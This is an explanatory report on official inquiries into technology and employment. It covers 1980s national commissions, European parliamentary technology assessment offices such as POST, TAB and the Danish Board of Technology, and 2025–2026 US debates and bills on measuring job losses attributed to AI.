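At first, however, the officials appeared to be wrong, because unemployment more than doubled between 1979 and 1984, to nearly 12 per cent. The main causes were high interest rates, a strong pound and the recession that followed. Researchers at the Policy Studies Institute surveyed factories in the early 1980s and attributed only around one in twenty of the lost manufacturing jobs to microelectronics. The officials had been right about the chip, but their advice did not help with the recession, which they had not been asked to forecast.

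In the Netherlands, Rathenau's group also recommended faster adoption. Rathenau had directed the physics laboratory at Philips, the country's largest electronics company. Unlike the other inquiries, his group asked for continuing study of how new technologies affect society, whether or not they threaten jobs.

### A union forecast in Australia

When he released the findings in *Report of the Committee of Inquiry into Technological Change in Australia* (1980), Prime Minister Malcolm Fraser said that his government had acted because of public debate and concern about "possible adverse consequences". The Australian Bank Employees Union's *Technology and the threats to jobs* gives a more specific cause, a dispute at the state telephone company, Telecom, over equipment that needed fewer technicians.

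The committee worked for 20 months, and Myers's *Technological change in Australia* (1980) filled four volumes. NZPA's *Technology urged on Australia*, a news agency report from August 1980, says the committee strongly favoured technology, along with changes to education and unions and better benefits for displaced workers. Trade unions had told the committee that computers would destroy almost two million Australian jobs by 1984. The bank employees' union rejected the findings in the subtitle of its own publication, which said technology threatened jobs "no matter what the Myers Committee said".

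Australia had about 6.3 million people in work in 1980, so the unions were forecasting the loss of nearly a third of all jobs in four years. In 1984 about 6.5 million people had jobs. Employment fell in the recession of 1982–83 but recovered within about a year. Robson, in *Technological Change and Employment in the 1980s*, thought opinions about technology were becoming more polarised as the economy got worse.

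The unions' figure is more plausible as a count of gross losses, like Snyder's forty thousand a week. If about a tenth of Australian jobs disappeared each year, as in many rich countries, two and a half million would have gone in four years. Computers would have caused only some of those losses.

Myers and his colleagues wanted the government to help workers displaced by technology. Within months, the economists Cassing and Hillman evaluated the scheme in *A social safety net for the impact of technical change* (1980). Any such scheme needs a rule for who counts as displaced by technology. A clerk may lose a job because the employer bought a computer, because it lost customers, or for both reasons, and the British surveys suggest that computers alone would explain few cases.

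### The American panel of 1987

Cyert's panel avoided this problem by recommending help for displaced workers whatever the reason they lost their jobs. Its report for the National Academies, *Technology and Employment*, makes a forecast similar to the automation commission's, that technological change would not "produce significant increases in total unemployment", although some people would suffer badly.

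The panel reasoned that a machine cuts the labour needed for each unit of output but also cuts costs. If competition then lowers the price, customers may buy enough extra to restore the lost jobs. If they don't want more of that product, they can spend the savings on something else, and other firms hire. This does not work if households save the money or a recession stops them from spending it. The panel had set aside policies to maintain demand as outside its task, so its forecast depended on others managing demand well.

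The panel blamed imports and weak exports for much of the job displacement of the previous seven years. It attributed these partly to the federal budget deficit, the high dollar of 1980–85 and American firms' slowness to adopt some technologies. It concluded that slow adoption would probably displace more workers than fast adoption.

The panel was more precise about the cost of helping displaced workers. It estimated that its proposed programmes would cost $131 million a year if 5 per cent of these workers took part and $786 million if 30 per cent did, or $2,620 per participant. These estimates are based on a million people a year losing jobs they had held for at least three years. The panel also gave a figure of 2.3 million for everyone who lost a job permanently. At the same cost per person, 30 per cent participation in that larger group would cost about $1.8 billion. The car workers' union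 and Ford had a similar scheme that enrolled 10 to 15 per cent of eligible workers. That rate would put the annual cost for the narrower group at $260 million to $390 million.

The million was a reasonable estimate, since the BLS count of 4.3 million displaced workers for 1985–89 comes to 860,000 a year.

The main forecast also proved accurate. Unemployment fell from 6.2 per cent in 1987 to 5.3 per cent in 1989, rose to 7.5 per cent in 1992 after a recession, and had fallen to 4.0 per cent by 2000. Over 20 million more Americans had jobs that year than in 1987.

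The panel's forecast about skills was less accurate. It did not expect technology by itself to raise or lower the overall level of skill the workforce needed, and thought young people with good reading, writing and arithmetic would "fare well". But professional and managerial jobs grew fast, and the pay gap between college graduates and everyone else widened. Men with only a high school education earned less in the mid-1990s, after inflation, than such men had in the late 1970s. Economists still disagree about how much of this was due to technology, but many came to think computers had raised demand for educated workers.

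### Adopt faster or lose more

By 1987 advisers in all five countries had reached much the same conclusion, that a country that automated slowly would lose jobs to one that automated quickly. The automation commission had little need for this argument, because foreign trade was a small part of the American economy in 1966.

Modernising faster than competitors is good advice for a single country. If French steelmakers modernise before the British, they may take British customers, but the two cannot both win the same customers. The benefit to all countries together has to come from lower prices and higher spending, as Cyert's panel explained. Japan is weak evidence for the advice. Its factories installed far more robots than anyone else's in the 1980s and its unemployment stayed below 3 per cent, but unemployment had been just as low in the 1960s, before the robots.

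The advice also suited the governments that asked for it, since those that wanted to support their computer industries could do so in the name of jobs. Nora and Minc were unusually open about this. They wanted France to lead an alliance of telecommunications agencies that could bargain with IBM, and regarded American control of networks and databases as a threat to national independence.

### What the inquiries left behind

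In June 1978 the left-wing weekly Tribune Socialiste warned readers not to take Nora and Minc's report too literally. It said little had come of earlier "lucid" and "objective" official reports on company reform and local government. The weekly was too pessimistic about this one. In the early 1980s the French telecommunications administration began giving telephone subscribers a free terminal called the Minitel, which people used to look up numbers, book trains and send messages until the service closed in 2012.

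An online Minitel archive calls Nora and Minc's book the precursor of the system, but engineers were already working on screen-based telephone services when Nora began, and the national data network that Minitel used opened in the year he reported. He and Minc probably gave the engineers political support and a useful word, *télématique*, for joining computers to telecommunications. Their proposal to split the telephone service from the post matches what later happened more closely. Parliament separated the two from 1991, but by then the European Commission was pressing member states to open up telecommunications.

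Nora had recommended permanent agencies to carry out the policy, and study groups to look into what the report left out. The government created a computing agency in 1979 and closed it in 1987. CREDOC, a French research institute, noted in 1981 that studies of automation had flourished in the 1960s, fallen out of fashion and revived after Nora and Minc's report. Missika, Pastré and Meyer's *Informatisation et emploi* (1981), on computers and employment, was the eleventh volume in an official series. None of this produced regular figures that could have shown, year by year, whether bank jobs were disappearing as forecast. The regulator collected its figures because it was interested in competition.

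The British studies left the fewest lasting institutions. In July 1978, before the think tank reported, the government announced £55 million to help firms use microprocessors, and it later paid for computers in schools. Margaret Thatcher abolished the think tank in 1983. The Dutch government opened regional centres to help smaller firms use chips, and in 1986 it set up a technology assessment office that is now named after Rathenau.

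In Australia the government referred the subject to a committee of its existing science council, which did not survive the 1990s. Workers gained more from the national arbitration tribunal, which ruled in a 1984 case brought by unions that employers should consult staff about major technological change and pay redundancy compensation. The House of Representatives Committee for Long Term Strategies (1995) later examined how work was changing and what this meant for families and young people.

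Congress passed laws on plant closures and displaced workers in 1988, a year after Cyert's panel published its book, but those laws had other backers. The panel's least noticed request was for experiments to find out which kinds of help for displaced workers were effective, because it had found few rigorous evaluations. New Jersey had begun one such experiment in 1986, assigning unemployed people at random to different kinds of help. Those who received help with job searches stopped claiming benefits sooner. In 1993 Congress required every state to identify the claimants most likely to run out of benefits and refer them to job-search services, and states still do this.

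## Parliamentary technology assessment offices in Europe

Between 1983 and 1990, France, Denmark, the Netherlands, the European Parliament, Britain and Germany each set up an office to advise politicians on technology. Most of the founders had looked at the US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), but none copied it closely. Five of the six still receive public money in 2026, three decades after Congress closed OTA. The Danish office lost its grant in 2012, the same year that a newer office in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, closed.

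### Adapting OTA

In most European countries the parties that control parliament also form the government. Their members can get advice from ministers, so they have little reason to pay for a second opinion that the opposition will quote against them. The German Christian Democrats proposed an assessment office in 1973, while in opposition, and the governing parties blocked it. The Christian Democrats took power in 1982, but the Bundestag, the lower house, did not agree on an office until 1989.

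The European offices were also much smaller than OTA. POST, the British one, had direct running costs of about £500,000 a year in 2012, according to the *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions* from EPTA, the network to which these offices belong. OTA's last full budget was more than 25 times that, though the British figure leaves out office space and computers.

The original design did not transfer well, as French-speaking Belgium shows. A university team toured assessment offices around the world and recommended that the Walloon government set up something close to OTA. Delvenne, Charlier and colleagues, in *De- and Re-Institutionalizing Technology Assessment in Contemporary Knowledge-Based Economies*, describe how the region's economic and social council objected that the plan did not suit Wallonia and ignored newer ideas, such as the Danish practice of involving citizens.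 The council later took on the job itself, but neither the Walloon parliament nor the government ever asked it for a study, and it gave up in 2002 after completing four.

| Office | Founded | Legal basis | Who governs it | Who pays | Main product | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPECST, France | 1983 | Act of parliament | 18 deputies and 18 senators | Parliament | Reports by members | Operating |
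| Danish Board of Technology | 1986 | Temporary act, then a permanent one in 1995 | Board without MPs | The state until 2012, then clients | Citizens' conferences and reports | Private foundation |
| Rathenau Institute, Netherlands | 1986 | Ministerial decree | Board that the minister appoints | Education ministry | Studies and public debates | Operating |
| STOA, European Parliament | 1987 | Parliament's internal rules | Panel of MEPs | Parliament | Studies by contractors | Operating |
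| POST, Britain | 1989 | Decisions of both Houses | Parliamentary officials, with an advisory board | Parliament; outside funders pay fellows | Four-page briefings | Operating |
| TAB, Germany | 1990 | Bundestag's rules of procedure | Research committee | Bundestag | Long reports | Operating under contract |
| Institute Society and Technology, Flanders | 2000 | Decree of the Flemish parliament | Eight MPs and eight experts | Flemish parliament | Studies and public debates | Closed in 2012 |

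### France: politicians as authors

OPECST's members are politicians, who investigate and write the reports themselves with help from parliamentary staff. A committee, the leadership of either chamber, a party group, 60 deputies or 40 senators can request a study. The office chooses one or more of its members to do it. They first advise on whether a full study is worthwhile, then hold hearings, visit sites and draft a report. Their colleagues vote on whether to publish it. Unlike OTA's staff, OPECST's members make recommendations.

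Nuclear waste is the best case for this design, because few assessments anywhere have such a clear link to legislation. In 1990 the French government suspended its search for burial sites after local protests. Christian Bataille, a Socialist deputy, investigated for OPECST and proposed more research before anyone chose a solution. In December 1991 Parliament passed a law along these lines, which gave researchers 15 years to study burial and two alternatives. Bataille steered the bill through the National Assembly, and people still call it the Bataille law.

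The weakness of OPECST's reports is that politicians with their own views write them. Opponents of nuclear power have long complained that the office is too friendly to the industry. Readers can at least see each author's name and party, which was harder with OTA's reports.

### Britain: four pages, many reviewers

The British campaign for a technology assessment office gained support in the late 1980s, after a parliamentary delegation visited OTA. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) began as a charity, and learned societies and scientific foundations paid for it for its first three years while members used its work. Both Houses took over the funding in 1992 and made the office permanent in 2000.

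POST's staff propose most of the subjects, and members, committees and outsiders suggest others. In 2012 a board of ten MPs, four peers and four scientists and engineers decided the programme at quarterly meetings. POST's *Editorial policy* now leaves the choice to the authors and the head of the office, who sometimes consult the board. The board, whose role *About our board* describes as advisory, now includes only five MPs. The staff therefore have more freedom than OTA's had, but fewer politicians have a personal reason to defend the office.

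Each POSTnote is written by a member of staff or a fellow. Fellows are typically doctoral students on three-month placements paid for by a research council, university or learned society. The writer reviews the published research, interviews people in universities, companies, government and charities, and summarises the findings in four pages. POST settled on that length after some experimenting, because busy members would not read anything longer. The notes set out the evidence and the range of opinion without recommending a policy.

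Colleagues and outside specialists then review the draft. Mountcastle (2020), a former fellow, received comments from more than 35 reviewers on a single POSTnote and found dealing with them by far the hardest part of the job. After publication, POST emails the note to subscribers and often holds a seminar. Parliamentary staff may include the note in the information pack for a debate. POST does not normally update its notes.

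Kumar and Cope (2008), then POST's chair and director, wrote that its longest and in many ways most influential study grew out of a Defence Committee inquiry in 2002. The study, on terrorist attacks on nuclear sites, came out in 2004. Recently the office has moved towards quicker work. Nine of the 15 briefings it published between 11 May and 16 July 2026 were "rapid responses", a faster format than the POSTnote.

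### Germany: a research institute under contract

In 1989 the Bundestag added a section on technology assessment to its rules of procedure, and in 1990 it contracted a nuclear research centre in Karlsruhe, now part of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, to run its technology assessment office, TAB. After a three-year trial the Bundestag switched to five-year contracts, and the Karlsruhe institute has held every one. If members became unhappy with the institute, they could change the contractor and keep the office.

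Any committee or party group can propose a subject, and TAB's staff advise on whether they could usefully study it. A small panel inside the research committee, with one member from each party group, then decides, normally by agreement. The governing parties therefore cannot fill the programme with their own topics, as Democratic chairs could at OTA for 20 years. The full committee formally commissions the study.

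The staff then draw up a plan and pay outside researchers for expert papers on parts of the subject. They discuss interim results with members and other specialists, and write the report themselves. The panel and the committee must accept the finished text, which confirms that TAB has done the work but does not endorse its conclusions. The Bundestag publishes the report as an official parliamentary paper and refers it to the relevant committees, and members sometimes debate it in the full chamber. The process often takes about two years, as an OTA study did, but it puts the report on a committee's agenda. In the British parliament, nobody has to respond to a POSTnote.

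TAB's best-known study examined the effects of a long, widespread power cut. The staff concluded in 2010 that within a few days the authorities would no longer be able to guarantee people essential supplies. Civil protection officials still cite the study. Germany has had no blackout on that scale since, so the conclusion has not been tested.

### The Netherlands and the European Parliament

The Dutch office is named after G. W. Rathenau, who led the 1979 advisory group on microelectronics. The education ministry pays for the institute and the national academy of sciences administers it, but the institute's board sets its work programme. It advises both parliament and government and organises public debates. In 2014 the Dutch Senate asked for advice on the ethics of connecting everyday devices to the internet, and the institute published its answer in 2017.

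STOA, now called the Panel for the Future of Science and Technology, consists of members of the European Parliament drawn from its committees. They choose the subjects, a small secretariat in the Parliament's research service manages the projects, and outside researchers write most of the studies. For many years these researchers included a consortium led by the Karlsruhe institute that runs TAB.

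### Denmark: citizens as assessors

The Danish Board of Technology differed most from OTA, because it let ordinary people make some of the assessments. In a consensus conference, about 15 citizens with no special knowledge of a technology spend two weekends learning about it and deciding what to ask. They then question experts in public for a day or two, write a statement they can all accept, and present it to politicians and the press. The first conference, in 1987, dealt with gene technology, and the citizens opposed public money for genetically modified animals. Parliament left such animals out of its biotechnology research programme. Other countries copied the method, and POST co-sponsored the first two British conferences.

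The 1995 act barred members of parliament from the board. The research minister chose the chairman and three members, and unions, employers, local authorities, research councils and adult education groups nominated the other seven. Parliament and government could suggest subjects, but the board chose them.

On 15 November 2011 all the main parties in the Danish parliament agreed to add 300 million kroner to a research reserve, bringing it to 986 million. They funded 3.5 per cent of the increase by ending the Danish Board of Technology's grant of 10.5 million kroner (about €1.4 million). The notes to the closure bill, Folketinget's *Forslag til Lov om ophævelse af lov om Teknologirådet* (2012), give no other reason for closing the board.

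The research minister, Morten Østergaard, said in his ministry's reply to a committee's questions, *Svar på L 79* (2012), that the decision to close the board was no criticism of its work. But the ministry had also remarked that in recent years the board had mainly organised conferences at parliament. NOAH, an environmental group, answered that 4,000 people in 38 countries had taken part in the board's 2009 consultation on climate change. It also pointed out that politicians had not involved citizens in the decision to close a body meant to involve them.

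The board defended itself in Teknologirådet's *Høringssvar vedr. udkast til lovforslag* (dated 2011, but it must have been written in January 2012). Its grant was no higher in cash terms than in 1995, and in 2011 it had signed European Union contracts worth 13 million kroner, more than the state would save. Those contracts probably ran for several years, so the annual income was smaller than that total. The board also overstated some of its influence. It said its work on chemicals had led to REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, but the European Commission and several larger countries had also wanted that law.

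The Danish Board of Technology's strongest complaint about the bill to abolish it was that no evaluation had been done. It had asked officials for an international evaluation in 2010 and again in 2011, because the law governing it was 15 years old, and it now proposed doing one in 2012. The research committee praised the board's independence and original thinking in Folketinget's *Betænkning over Forslag til lov om ophævelse af lov om Teknologirådet* (2012) but recommended passing the bill unchanged, and Parliament passed it without an evaluation.

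Directors of assessment bodies across Europe protested in an open letter (EPTA, 2011), noting that the board was leading a €5.4 million EU project to help other countries set up similar offices. The head of the Flemish institute signed the letter less than four weeks after the Flemish parliament had decided to close the institute.

The board's staff continued their work as a private foundation from June 2012. Østergaard refused it a fixed grant and said it would have to compete for work like anyone else. The foundation expected a turnover of about 9 million kroner a year, less than the board's old grant alone. It merged with another Danish organisation in 2023 and became Democracy X in 2024, according to EPTA's *Denmark*. It still runs public consultations, but since 2017 it has been only an associate member of the network.

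### Flanders: parliament stops paying for research

The Flemish parliament created its technology assessment institute in 2000 and put eight of its own members on the 16-person board. In November 2010 the parliament's leadership asked a working group of politicians to review three bodies attached to parliament. The group's Green member walked out in May 2011, complaining that the others were prejudiced and had settled on closure too quickly. In October 2011 the leadership decided to stop the institute's work by the end of 2012.

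The stated reason was that a parliament should not finance research that others could do better. The politicians suggested that a committee of members and scientists could advise parliament instead, as in Catalonia, but EPTA records that they dropped this idea within months. The Flemish government moved the research and much of the budget to VITO, a technology research organisation, so parliament lost its adviser. Van Oudheusden (2013) found that the working group had settled the institute's future in private, and that the press paid far more attention to the other two bodies under review.

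### Why the others lasted

Having their own laws did not protect these offices. OTA, OPECST, the Danish board and the Flemish institute each had its own law, but only OPECST kept its public role. POST, TAB, STOA and the Rathenau Institute have weaker legal foundations, and all four survive. Eight cases are too few to show that having its own law harms an office.

Being cheap did not help much either, since Denmark, like Congress in 1995, saved very little by closing its office.

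Regular use by members seems to matter more. OPECST's members write its reports, TAB's subjects come from all the party groups, and in 2012 about 220 MPs, a third of the House of Commons, had asked to receive every POSTnote. In Denmark demand was falling, and members had asked for far fewer hearings in the previous five years. According to EPTA, hostility between the left and right blocs had reduced their interest in independent assessments. Maja Horst, whose work Delvenne and colleagues discuss, adds that Danes had come to take public debate about technology for granted and many had never heard of the board.

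The Flemish closure is harder to explain, because half of the institute's board were members of parliament. Delvenne and colleagues suggest that party politics played a part. Left-wing and green parties had founded technology assessment in Flanders, as they had in many other countries, while its practitioners presented it as neutral. That explanation fits the Green member's walk-out but not the Danish closure, which a centre-left government proposed and every large party agreed to.

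### What anyone has measured

POST has the best evidence that politicians use its work, but that evidence is thin. In a 2009 survey of 52 randomly selected members of both Houses, reported in slides by POST (2012), 90 per cent said they used POST to inform debates and 50 per cent used it in committee work. Four per cent of MPs and 13 per cent of peers said they would not use it at all, which probably means one MP and three peers. With a sample this small, the 50 per cent could easily be off by ten points. The answers may also overstate use, because politicians have a reason to tell an interviewer that they read the evidence.

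A later two-year project with University College London asked about research in general. *Windsor MP Welcomes Landmark Study Examining Use of Research by Parliamentarians*, by Adam Afriyie, the MP who then chaired POST, reports that nearly all members and their staff considered research useful. Their opinion doesn't show whether a briefing changed a vote or a clause in a bill.

Comparative researchers have mostly described how the offices work. The Danish-led EU project PACITA produced *TA Practices in Europe* (2012), and Ganzevles, van Est and Nentwich (2014) used the project to build a general model of how such offices relate to parliament, government, science and the public. The model is useful for designing an office, but it cannot be used to rank designs because there is no common measure of influence. The project's members assumed that other countries could learn from existing offices,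 but a Walloon partner interviewed in Rathenau Instituut's *Our foreign partners (5)* had concluded that good practice is hard to transfer between countries.

According to EPTA's table, POST's influence is hard to assess because members are difficult to survey and POST is only one of many organisations sending them material on science. Tracing individual cases, such as the Bataille law, is more convincing, but supporters tend to choose the successes. No one seems to have systematically checked the offices' forecasts the way BLS checks its own.

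### Work on artificial intelligence

The network's members published a joint report on generative AI in 2023, in time for their annual conference in Barcelona, and presented it as a guide for policymakers and the public (EPTA, 2023). OPECST published its own report on the subject, with 18 recommendations, in November 2024.

The offices have since moved to narrower questions. In 2026 EPTA's *Parliamentary Science Advice* listed two new TAB projects, one on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, and one on using AI to help draft laws and turn legal rules into computer code. TAB had also written a short paper on AI interpreters. POST covered AI in cyber defence in June, and in July it covered software that estimates a person's age from a photograph, which pornography sites and asylum services might use. GAO, an associate member of EPTA, was also working on AI and cybersecurity.

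POST's staff sometimes use AI tools to find information or polish drafts, but people write and review everything the office publishes. Speed is a bigger problem for TAB. If its study of AI agents takes the usual two years, the Bundestag will receive it in about 2028.

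## Inquiries into AI and jobs, 2025–2026

European assessment offices have mostly summarised research on AI. In the United States, legislators and economists are arguing about whether people are already losing jobs to AI, and how to tell. In 1962, Kennedy's Advisory Committee lacked the data to answer the same question about automation. Several states and members of Congress now want to collect such data from employers, and a private commission plans to report on AI and work in 2027.

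### Missing hires

Most of the argument is about hiring, because there is little sign of mass layoffs. The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group that promotes retraining, published the largest estimate in November 2026, of about 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs. They extended the 2005–19 growth of white-collar employment to the present, which gives about 33.4 million jobs, compared with an actual number of about 31.9 million. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, quote the researchers' view that employers never hired these workers in the first place. This is the same idea as John Snyder's "silent firings" of the 1960s, but others can check the calculation behind the new estimate.

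The calculation depends on the assumed trend. The gap is 4.5 per cent of expected employment and built up over about seven years. If other causes slowed white-collar employment growth by two-thirds of a percentage point a year after 2019, they would account for the whole gap. The researchers name two possible causes, higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. The timing also suggests that AI was not the only cause. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, but the decline began only five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, when few companies could have reorganised their work around it. A general slump is a poor explanation, though, because the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs in the same period.

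The researchers also looked at job advertisements. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of advertisements in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8 per cent below its 2021–26 average, while in the economy as a whole it hardly changed. This is better evidence about AI than the 1.5 million figure because the comparison rules out causes that affected all industries alike. The fall could still reflect something specific to the industries that use AI most, such as technology companies' heavy hiring in 2021 and 2022.

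Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford compare groups of workers instead of extending a trend. In their first paper, in 2025, they used records from ADP, which handles payroll for millions of Americans, to compare young workers in jobs exposed to AI, such as programming, with other workers at the same firms. This method removes the effect of anything that affects a whole firm, such as falling sales. In August 2026, in a paper whose title begins "No Widespread Displacement", they reported that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs was 19 per cent below that of their peers.

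The two findings are compatible. A 19 per cent gap can open without any fall in employment if the number of young people in exposed jobs stays at 100 while the comparison group grows from 100 to 123. The young workers affected are also a small part of the workforce. The method cannot rule out other causes affecting the same age group in the same occupations, such as firms hiring fewer junior programmers because borrowing became more expensive.

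Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026). Canadian employers also hired fewer young people for jobs with little exposure to AI, so something else must explain at least part of the decline in youth hiring. AI could still have contributed in a few occupations without much effect on the national average. American computer science may be one such field. *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads* (Palmer, 2026) reported that for some recent graduates, especially in that field, looking for work was as hard as in a major recession.

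Liya Palagashvili, an economist at the Mercatus Center, gave probably the fairest short reading of the American figures at a Senate hearing in July 2026. She said that the data on young workers looked more like slower hiring than layoffs, and that some of the slowdown may have begun before the main generative AI models came out (Roll Call, *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts*, 2026).

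### Layoffs attributed to AI

Another approach is to ask why people lost their jobs, but the answers vary greatly. The figures in the table come from Giella's *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (2026) and the National Law Review's *New York Bill Could Create the Nation's First System* (2026).

| Count | Who gives the reason | Share attributed to AI |
|---|---|---|
| New York layoff notices since 2025 | Employers, on an official form | None |
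| Gallup poll, June 2026 | Laid-off workers, asked for the main reason | 1% of workers |
| Challenger, Gray & Christmas, January–November 2026 | Employers, in announcements of job cuts | 21% of announced cuts |
| SkillSyncer, to 1 July 2026 | Employers, counting AI or automation as a contributing cause | 56% of layoff events |

Challenger, an outplacement firm, counted 142,393 job cuts that employers attributed to AI, up from 54,694 at the same point in 2025. The 21 per cent figure is less alarming than it looks, because the firm counts only announced cuts. In recent years American employers have laid off or dismissed roughly 1.7 million people in a typical month. At that rate, the cuts attributed to AI would be a little under 1 per cent of all layoffs and dismissals over 11 months. That is close to Gallup's figure, so the two counts that seem furthest apart may describe much the same thing.

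Employers have reasons to tell investors and state officials different things about AI and job cuts. A company with weak sales may prefer to tell investors that AI has made it more efficient. Oracle's workforce fell from 162,000 to 141,000 in a year, and the company said in its annual filing that its use of AI had led to job reductions, but not how many. On a state form that unions and reporters will read, the same kind of company may prefer to leave AI out. Gallup also warned that its figure might be too low, because AI can lead to a reorganisation that nobody attributes to it.

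### What is law and what is only proposed

New York added a question about AI to its layoff notices in 2025. A Connecticut law in force since October 2026 also uses layoff notices to find out whether AI or other technology was behind a workforce reduction. California Governor Gavin Newsom signed a similar law on 30 September, one of several on AI at work described in ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). It takes effect in July 2027. Under the late-August version (summarised in GovBuddy's *SB 951*), employers would list the job functions that AI would take over, and the state would publish quarterly totals and produce a report by January 2028.

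These laws apply only to large layoffs, so they don't cover the slow hiring that most economists are arguing about. New York's legislature went further in June 2026 by passing the AI Labor Information Act, which would require publicly traded companies and any business with more than 50 employees to report each year how many workers AI had displaced, how many it had led them to hire, and how many positions they had left empty because of it. The state would publish the results by industry, region and size of business, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). Companies that failed to report could pay up to $500 a day. Governor Kathy Hochul has until the end of the year to sign or veto the act.

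Congress has passed nothing comparable. *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts*, a June 2026 paper by Suchet Mittal and Sam Manning of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, compared six bills that members introduced in the year to 15 March 2026. It found two priorities, better data and more training. Mittal and Manning doubted that anyone could reliably attribute layoffs to AI, or that training schemes could grow quickly enough if jobs were lost faster than in the past.

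Members have since introduced more bills. All of them lapse when this Congress ends in early January, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

| Measure | Main provision | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New York layoff notices | Employers disclose whether AI is related to a layoff | In force since 2025 |
| Connecticut Public Act 26-15 | The same, with rules on AI in hiring decisions | In force since October 2026 |
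| California SB 951 | Notice of large layoffs caused by AI; quarterly state totals | Law, in effect from July 2027 |
| New York AI Labor Information Act | Annual employer reports on AI and staffing | Awaiting the governor |
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Quarterly employer reports to the Labor Department | Proposed in both chambers |
| AI Workforce PREPARE Act | New survey questions and a research hub | Proposed in the Senate |
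| Workforce Transparency Act | Voluntary data on how people use AI at work | Proposed in the Senate |
| Economy of the Future Commission Act | Temporary commission inside the legislative branch | Proposed in the Senate |

Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, used the July hearing to promote the PREPARE Act. Under the bill, the Labor Department would add questions about AI to federal surveys, hire AI specialists, follow workers as they moved between jobs, and set up an AI Workforce Research Hub. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had already called for a hub, so the bill would turn a White House instruction into a legal duty. Britain's government announced its own AI and the Future of Work Unit in January 2026 to monitor AI's effects on jobs and advise ministers.

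The *Workforce Transparency Act* (2026), a Senate bill from Mark Warner and Ted Budd, would let AI providers and their business customers send the department totals showing how much people used AI for tasks such as writing, coding or translation. Providers already have this information, and it would arrive faster than any survey. But participation would be voluntary, and heavy use of a coding tool does not show whether a firm employs fewer programmers.

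Monroe (2026), in *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence*, maps the data that federal agencies already collect. The Census Bureau, for example, regularly asks a sample of businesses whether they use AI. Palagashvili wanted officials to link these answers to the same firms' hiring and wages, and employers to add each worker's occupation to the wage records they already file. Researchers could then compare firms that adopted AI with similar firms that had not, without relying on managers to say what caused a layoff.

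### One quarter at an insurance company

The *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025), which Warner introduced in the Senate with Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, would instead rely on managers' answers. It would cover every publicly traded company and federal agency, and the Labor Department would decide which large private businesses to add.

Suppose a listed insurance company employs 600 people to process claims. In April it installs AI software that lets each of them handle 10 per cent more claims. In the same month it loses a large customer, and the number of claims falls by 5 per cent. It now needs about 518 processors (600 × 0.95 ÷ 1.10), 82 fewer than before. It lays off 60 people and does not replace 22 others who resign. It also hires eight engineers to run the software and retrains 30 processors for other work.

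By 30 July the company would have to give the Labor Department its industry code and the numbers of layoffs, hires, positions it decided not to refill and people in retraining, counting only those "substantially due" to AI. BLS would publish a summary and the underlying data on its website by 29 August, and the department would send the report to Congress. Twice a year the department would estimate the net effect on jobs.

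The company can easily count the engineers and the retraining, but for the other two numbers it has to decide why it needs 82 fewer processors. It would have needed 55 fewer if it had adopted the software and kept the customer, and 30 fewer if it had lost the customer without adopting the software. The software therefore accounts for 52 to 55 of the 82, depending on which change the company counts first. Leon Greenberg of the Bureau of Labor Statistics split factory job losses in a similar way in the 1960s.

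The question in the bill, however, is whether AI was a substantial cause of each layoff, and all 82 lost positions had the same two causes, AI and the loss of a customer. The natural answer is therefore 82, but a manager who thinks the lost customer forced the decision could report none. The bill does not define "substantially", and it includes no audits or penalties and no extra money for BLS, which is already short of staff.

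California's experience suggests that changing the wording would not solve the problem. An early draft of its law covered positions eliminated "in whole or primarily" because of AI or other automation, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. Thomson Reuters (2026) reports that by June it covered only layoffs caused "in whole" by them. An Assembly committee then proposed "in whole or in substantial part", according to the California Assembly analysis. The next table applies each test to the insurance company, assuming that all its cuts are layoffs made within a month. The last column shows a second case in which claims fall by 15 per cent and the software raises output per person by only 3 per cent, so the company needs 105 fewer people.

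| Test | Where it appears | Layoffs counted, first case | Layoffs counted, second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| "In whole" | California bill, June 2026 | 0 | 0 |
| "In whole or primarily" | Earlier California draft | 82 | 0 |
| "In whole or in substantial part" | California bill, late August | 82 | 0 or 105 |
| "Substantially due" | Federal bill | 82 | 0 or 105 |
| "In whole or in part" | New York's AI Labor Information Act | 82 | 105 |
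| Jobs the software accounts for | Arithmetic | 52–55 | 15–17 |

None of the tests gives the right answer in either case. Errors in both directions might partly cancel when BLS added up thousands of companies' answers, but there is no reason to expect them to do so exactly. Critics of the New York bill made a similar point. David Kertai of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, said employers' answers would be inconsistent because most AI tools make workers more productive and do not directly replace them.

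The federal bill would also miss many of the jobs that matter most in the current dispute, because a company would report an unfilled position only if someone had held it in the previous quarter. If white-collar employment peaked at about 32.6 million in 2023, around 800,000 of the 1.5 million missing jobs were never created, so companies would not report them. One version of the California bill would have covered a few of these by requiring employers to tell the state when they permanently stopped hiring for an occupation because of AI.

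The federal bill would also leave out law firms, which are usually partnerships, unless the department added them. The law firm Baker McKenzie cut between 600 and 1,000 employees in February 2026 as part of a shift towards AI. A translation agency whose customers started using free software might also report nothing, because it had not automated anything itself.

The reports could still be useful. Officials could look into an industry where the numbers rose suddenly, and a company's answers might be comparable from quarter to quarter even if they were wrong. Collecting the reports need not cost much. California's employment department expected an earlier version of the state's scheme to cost $1.8 million to set up and at least $400,000 a year to run, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 951* (2026). But a total of "jobs lost to AI" published by a government agency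 would invite the same misuse as Snyder's figure of forty thousand a week.

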